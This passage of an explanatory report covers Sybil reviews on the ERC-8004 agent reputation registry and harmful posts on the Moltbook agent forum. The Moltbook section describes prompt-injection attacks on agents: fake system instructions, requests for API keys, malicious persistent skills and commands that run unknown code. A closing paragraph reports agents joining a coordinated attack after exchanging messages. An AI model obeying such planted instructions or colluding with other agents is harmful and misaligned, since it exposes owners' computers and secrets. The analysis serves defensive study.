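| Reviewers flagged | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews by flagged reviewers | 37.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
| Rated agents left with no reviews | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |

Across the three blockchains, 84% of the rated agents (28,926 of 34,461) would have no reviews left. The paper's appendix breaks the agents down by type and gives slightly different shares of 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8%.

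Unrelated people can also get their first cryptocurrency from the same place, since an exchange may pay out to thousands of customers from a handful of wallets. Xiong and colleagues left out funders that are smart contracts, but exchanges often pay from ordinary wallets, and neither the paper nor its appendices describe removing those. Tracing the money back several steps makes mistakes more likely. Two strangers who each got their first money from a friend would count as one group if both friends had used the same exchange. A platform that gives each new user a few cents for fees could also make all its users look like Sybils.

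On Base, 770 reviews cited a payment, and the test flagged 713 of them, or 92.6%, the same share as among reviews with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed payment is weak evidence that a review is genuine, because nobody verifies the claim. But they also report that 669 of these reviews cite a reference that matches a real payment, in all but one case into the escrow of the ACP marketplace. At least 612 of the flagged reviews must therefore cite real payments. Sybils may have made those payments or copied the references from the public record, but the test may also have flagged real customers of that marketplace.

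The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence of coordination than their shared funding, since one exchange wallet can fund many unrelated customers. On BNB Smart Chain, one wallet funded 20 reviewers that together wrote 21,863 reviews, almost three-quarters of that blockchain's total. About 73% of their ratings were exactly 70, and they posted 6,295 reviews in their busiest 24 hours.

On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. The shared-funder test left these wallets out because a smart contract had funded them, so it can miss coordinated reviewers as well as flag honest ones. The percentages in the table are therefore rough estimates, but there is good evidence that a few operators wrote a large share of the reviews on BNB Smart Chain.

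Coordinated reviewers aren't always trying to raise agents' scores. Among agents with some unflagged reviews, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 7 points on Ethereum, but raised it by 10.3 points on BNB Smart Chain and 9 points on Base. The Base figure is uncertain because the appendix gives a change of 0.2 points. Some of the flagged wallets may belong to automatic rating services, since common tags on Base include "trustscore" and "contractrisk". A service that scans agents and posts honest results from fifty wallets isn't committing fraud, but a buyer that counts wallets would mistake it for fifty customers.

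The pattern on Ethereum looks more like self-promotion. Among reviewed agents with a valid file and a listed service, 81% had been rated by flagged reviewers, a far higher share than among agents with no file. When those reviewers' ratings were removed, the scores of the agents that had other reviews fell by a median of 15.9 points. The agents a buyer would be most likely to hire therefore had the most inflated scores.

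This complicates OB-David's more hopeful finding, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, that agents with more activity on the blockchain tended to have better reputations after adjustment. The study examined Ethereum data up to 9 June 2026. It suggests that the registry partly reflects what agents do elsewhere, but doesn't claim to establish cause and effect. An owner promoting its agent might produce the same association by being active on the blockchain and also arranging for good reviews.

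### Were the averages ever meant as scores?

The standard's supporters can reply that nobody should have used the raw averages. A 2025 post on Ethereum's developer forum said that users would always combine and filter ratings rather than decide whether to trust an agent from a single one. The live version reflects this view by requiring anyone who calls its summary function to list the reviewers to include, because unfiltered results are vulnerable to Sybil spam. The caller can also select one tag or leave the calculation to an outside service.

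This is a fair defence of the design. If the furniture maker's agent already trusted twenty reviewers, it could request only their ratings, and other reviews wouldn't affect the result. But an agent that has just joined has no such list, and Xiong and colleagues point out that the services that were supposed to rate reviewers don't exist yet. A project called Helixa scores agents on Base from 0 to 100, but to use the score, a buyer would have to trust Helixa.

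Filtering also conflicts with privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* observes that a buyer can choose reviewers only if it can identify them on the blockchain. A firm that reviews its suppliers on the blockchain would therefore show competitors whom it hires, unless it could prove that it was a trusted reviewer without revealing its identity.

Xiong and colleagues shared their findings with the standard's proposers and revised the paper after getting comments. They recommend several changes to the standard, but each leaves a problem.

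| Proposed change | What it would prevent | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| One standard test of whether an agent is active | Placeholders filling the search results | An active agent may still do bad work |
| A list of tags with fixed units and ranges | Averages that mix money with scores out of 5 | False ratings on the correct scale |
| A median or trimmed mean, with a limit per reviewer | One extreme rating deciding the result | An attacker can use many wallets |
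| Reviews that must cite a verified payment or task | Reviews from wallets that never hired anyone | An attacker can hire itself |
| Deposits, or weights based on payments, that make influence expensive | Buying a reputation for a few cents | Someone must settle disputes, and rich attackers can pay |
| Limits on groups of reviewers with the same funder | Hundreds of wallets paid from one source | Attackers can vary the source, while honest customers of one exchange may share a limit |

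The limit per reviewer addresses repeat reviews by a single wallet, such as one on Base that had reviewed the same agent 1,181 times. The median still fails once false ratings outnumber honest ones, and can then be less accurate than the mean. For example, if an agent has four honest ratings of 80, adding five false ratings of 100 raises the median to 100 but the mean only to 91.1.

Requiring a payment would do more, provided the software checked that the reviewer had paid the agent it was rating. Mondego could still pay itself from a second wallet, so Ramji and colleagues follow payments through providers the buyer already uses. Xiong and colleagues also advise against combining an agent's scores from several blockchains until each is better protected. Otherwise an attacker could build a reputation on the blockchain where reviews are cheapest and use it on all the others.

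### Harmful posts on Moltbook

Agents on Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, write free text for one another, whereas ERC-8004 stores short, structured entries. The site had more than 1.5 million agents by 27 February 2026. Programs such as OpenClaw let agents keep files, install new abilities (called skills) and run commands on their owners' computers. A post that persuades such an agent could therefore cause damage outside the site.

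In *When Agents Talk* (2026), the security company 10a Labs examined 228,684 posts that more than 39,500 accounts published between 28 January and 13 February. A language model first filtered out the harmless posts and then sorted the rest by type.

| Category | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 186,891 | 81.72% |
| Toxic, such as insults and harassment | 8,453 | 3.7% |
| Manipulative, such as fear appeals and demands for obedience | 29,449 | 12.88% |
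| Malicious, such as scams and theft of passwords | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, but with no type assigned | 513 | 0.22% |

Harmful posts make up 18.28% of the total, but 70% of them are classed as manipulative, which is the least reliable category. Experts who reviewed about 400 of the model's decisions disagreed with it most often on these posts. The definition is also broad, covering flattery and hostile talk about humans. An agent that pretends to found a religion and tells its followers to obey might count as manipulative even if no one is in danger. Without the manipulative category, the harmful share is 5.4%.

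The malicious posts are better established, because a security expert reviewed those that the model had flagged. Even this category is mixed, however. Its second-largest group consisted of predictions that civilisation would collapse, all from two accounts. Other posts contained recognisable attacks:

- One offered free access to a Claude model through an unfamiliar server. An agent that accepted would send that server all its prompts, and the server's owner could read them and alter the replies.
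- Another invited agents to join a project by running a single command, which would download unknown instructions and execute them on the owner's computer.
- A third offered a new skill whose file would stay in the agent's folder, so that the instructions could affect later tasks too.
- Some just asked agents for their secret API keys.

10a Labs sorted the malicious posts into 74 classes. It found some of these posts in ordinary discussions about trading and agent tools, so avoiding certain topics would only partly protect an agent. If 1.48% of posts were malicious, an agent that read 100 posts at random would have about a 77% chance (1 − 0.9852¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one. The actual chance depends on which posts the site displays, and a scam that nobody comments on may reach few readers.

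A single operator could also fill much of the site. On 31 January, the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman posted 7,179 messages, and 10a Labs believes that one person probably controlled both. They posted 4,999 times in their busiest minute and 1,018 times in the next busiest. Some of the messages were fake system instructions for agents to vote for and follow the accounts.

These two accounts produced 3% of all the posts in the study. If all their posts counted as harmful, they produced 17% of the harmful posts, and 15.6% of everyone else's posts were harmful. A few days later, Moltbook introduced a test to keep out ordinary scripts. The test may not be much of an obstacle, since a person can solve it by hand or have a language model do it.

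### Who was really talking?

A post from an agent's account may come from the agent's model acting on its own, from the model closely following its owner's instructions, or from a person. Owners write files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting habits, and 10a Labs compares the agents to programmable personas. People can post directly through an agent's account. Journalists and security researchers also reported that an exposed database had let outsiders take control of agents on the site.

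*The Moltbook Illusion*, a 2026 study by N. Li that 10a Labs cites, estimated that humans may have influenced most of the active accounts. It also attributed the site's best-known themes, such as consciousness, new religions and hostility to people, to human direction. If so, a post announcing the end of humanity is better evidence about the agent's owner than about how agents behave when left alone.

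Whether a person or an agent wrote a post matters less for security, because a command that steals API keys is equally dangerous either way. But researchers need evidence of who wrote Moltbook's posts before they can use them to tell whether agents deceive one another without being told to.

They also don't show how often the attacks worked. 10a Labs measured what agents could have read, and did not try to measure whether they obeyed it or whether anyone's computer was harmed. Someone could find out by counting how many agents downloaded a malicious file, or by checking whether accounts that read an order to vote for a post then did so. The answer would probably vary greatly between models, as responses to injected instructions did in Bansal and colleagues' simulated marketplace.

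### Do the agents influence one another?

Studies of Moltbook have mixed findings. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (Chen et al., 2026) found discussions that resemble peer learning among people, which suggests that agents may pass on useful techniques. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (M. Li et al., 2026) found that some agents kept writing varied posts instead of adopting the site's general style. 10a Labs, which summarises both studies, also cites work that found unusual patterns in how the agents' conversations and networks form.

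These findings can all be true, since an agent may adopt a technical tip without changing how it writes. They are also hard to interpret, because two agents that post about memory problems on the same day may have read each other's posts, received similar instructions from their owners, or got the same habits from a shared model, as in Bin Tareaf's naming games.

Comment counts are inconclusive too. 10a Labs reports unusually high engagement with philosophical posts, but posts on consciousness and subjective experience averaged 2,584 comments each, while posts about problems with testing connections averaged 4,000. The figures are also inconsistent. The study gives a total of over 140,000 comments for its 4,943 most-discussed posts, but its averages imply about 229,000 for the 294 posts on memory alone. Software can also post comments automatically, so the commenters in a long thread may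 have paid very little attention to what anyone wrote.

A controlled test would give clearer evidence. The site could randomly choose which agents see a post with a harmless new tip, such as a better way to store notes, and compare how many agents in each group start using the tip. Because the choice is random, any consistent difference would be due to the post. The number of agents that adopted the tip later without seeing the post would show how far it had spread.

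Stronger evidence of influence comes from a closed system. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined an attack after exchanging messages. One developer had built all the agents and ran them in its own test, so outside agents could not join and the agents did not need to establish who the others were.
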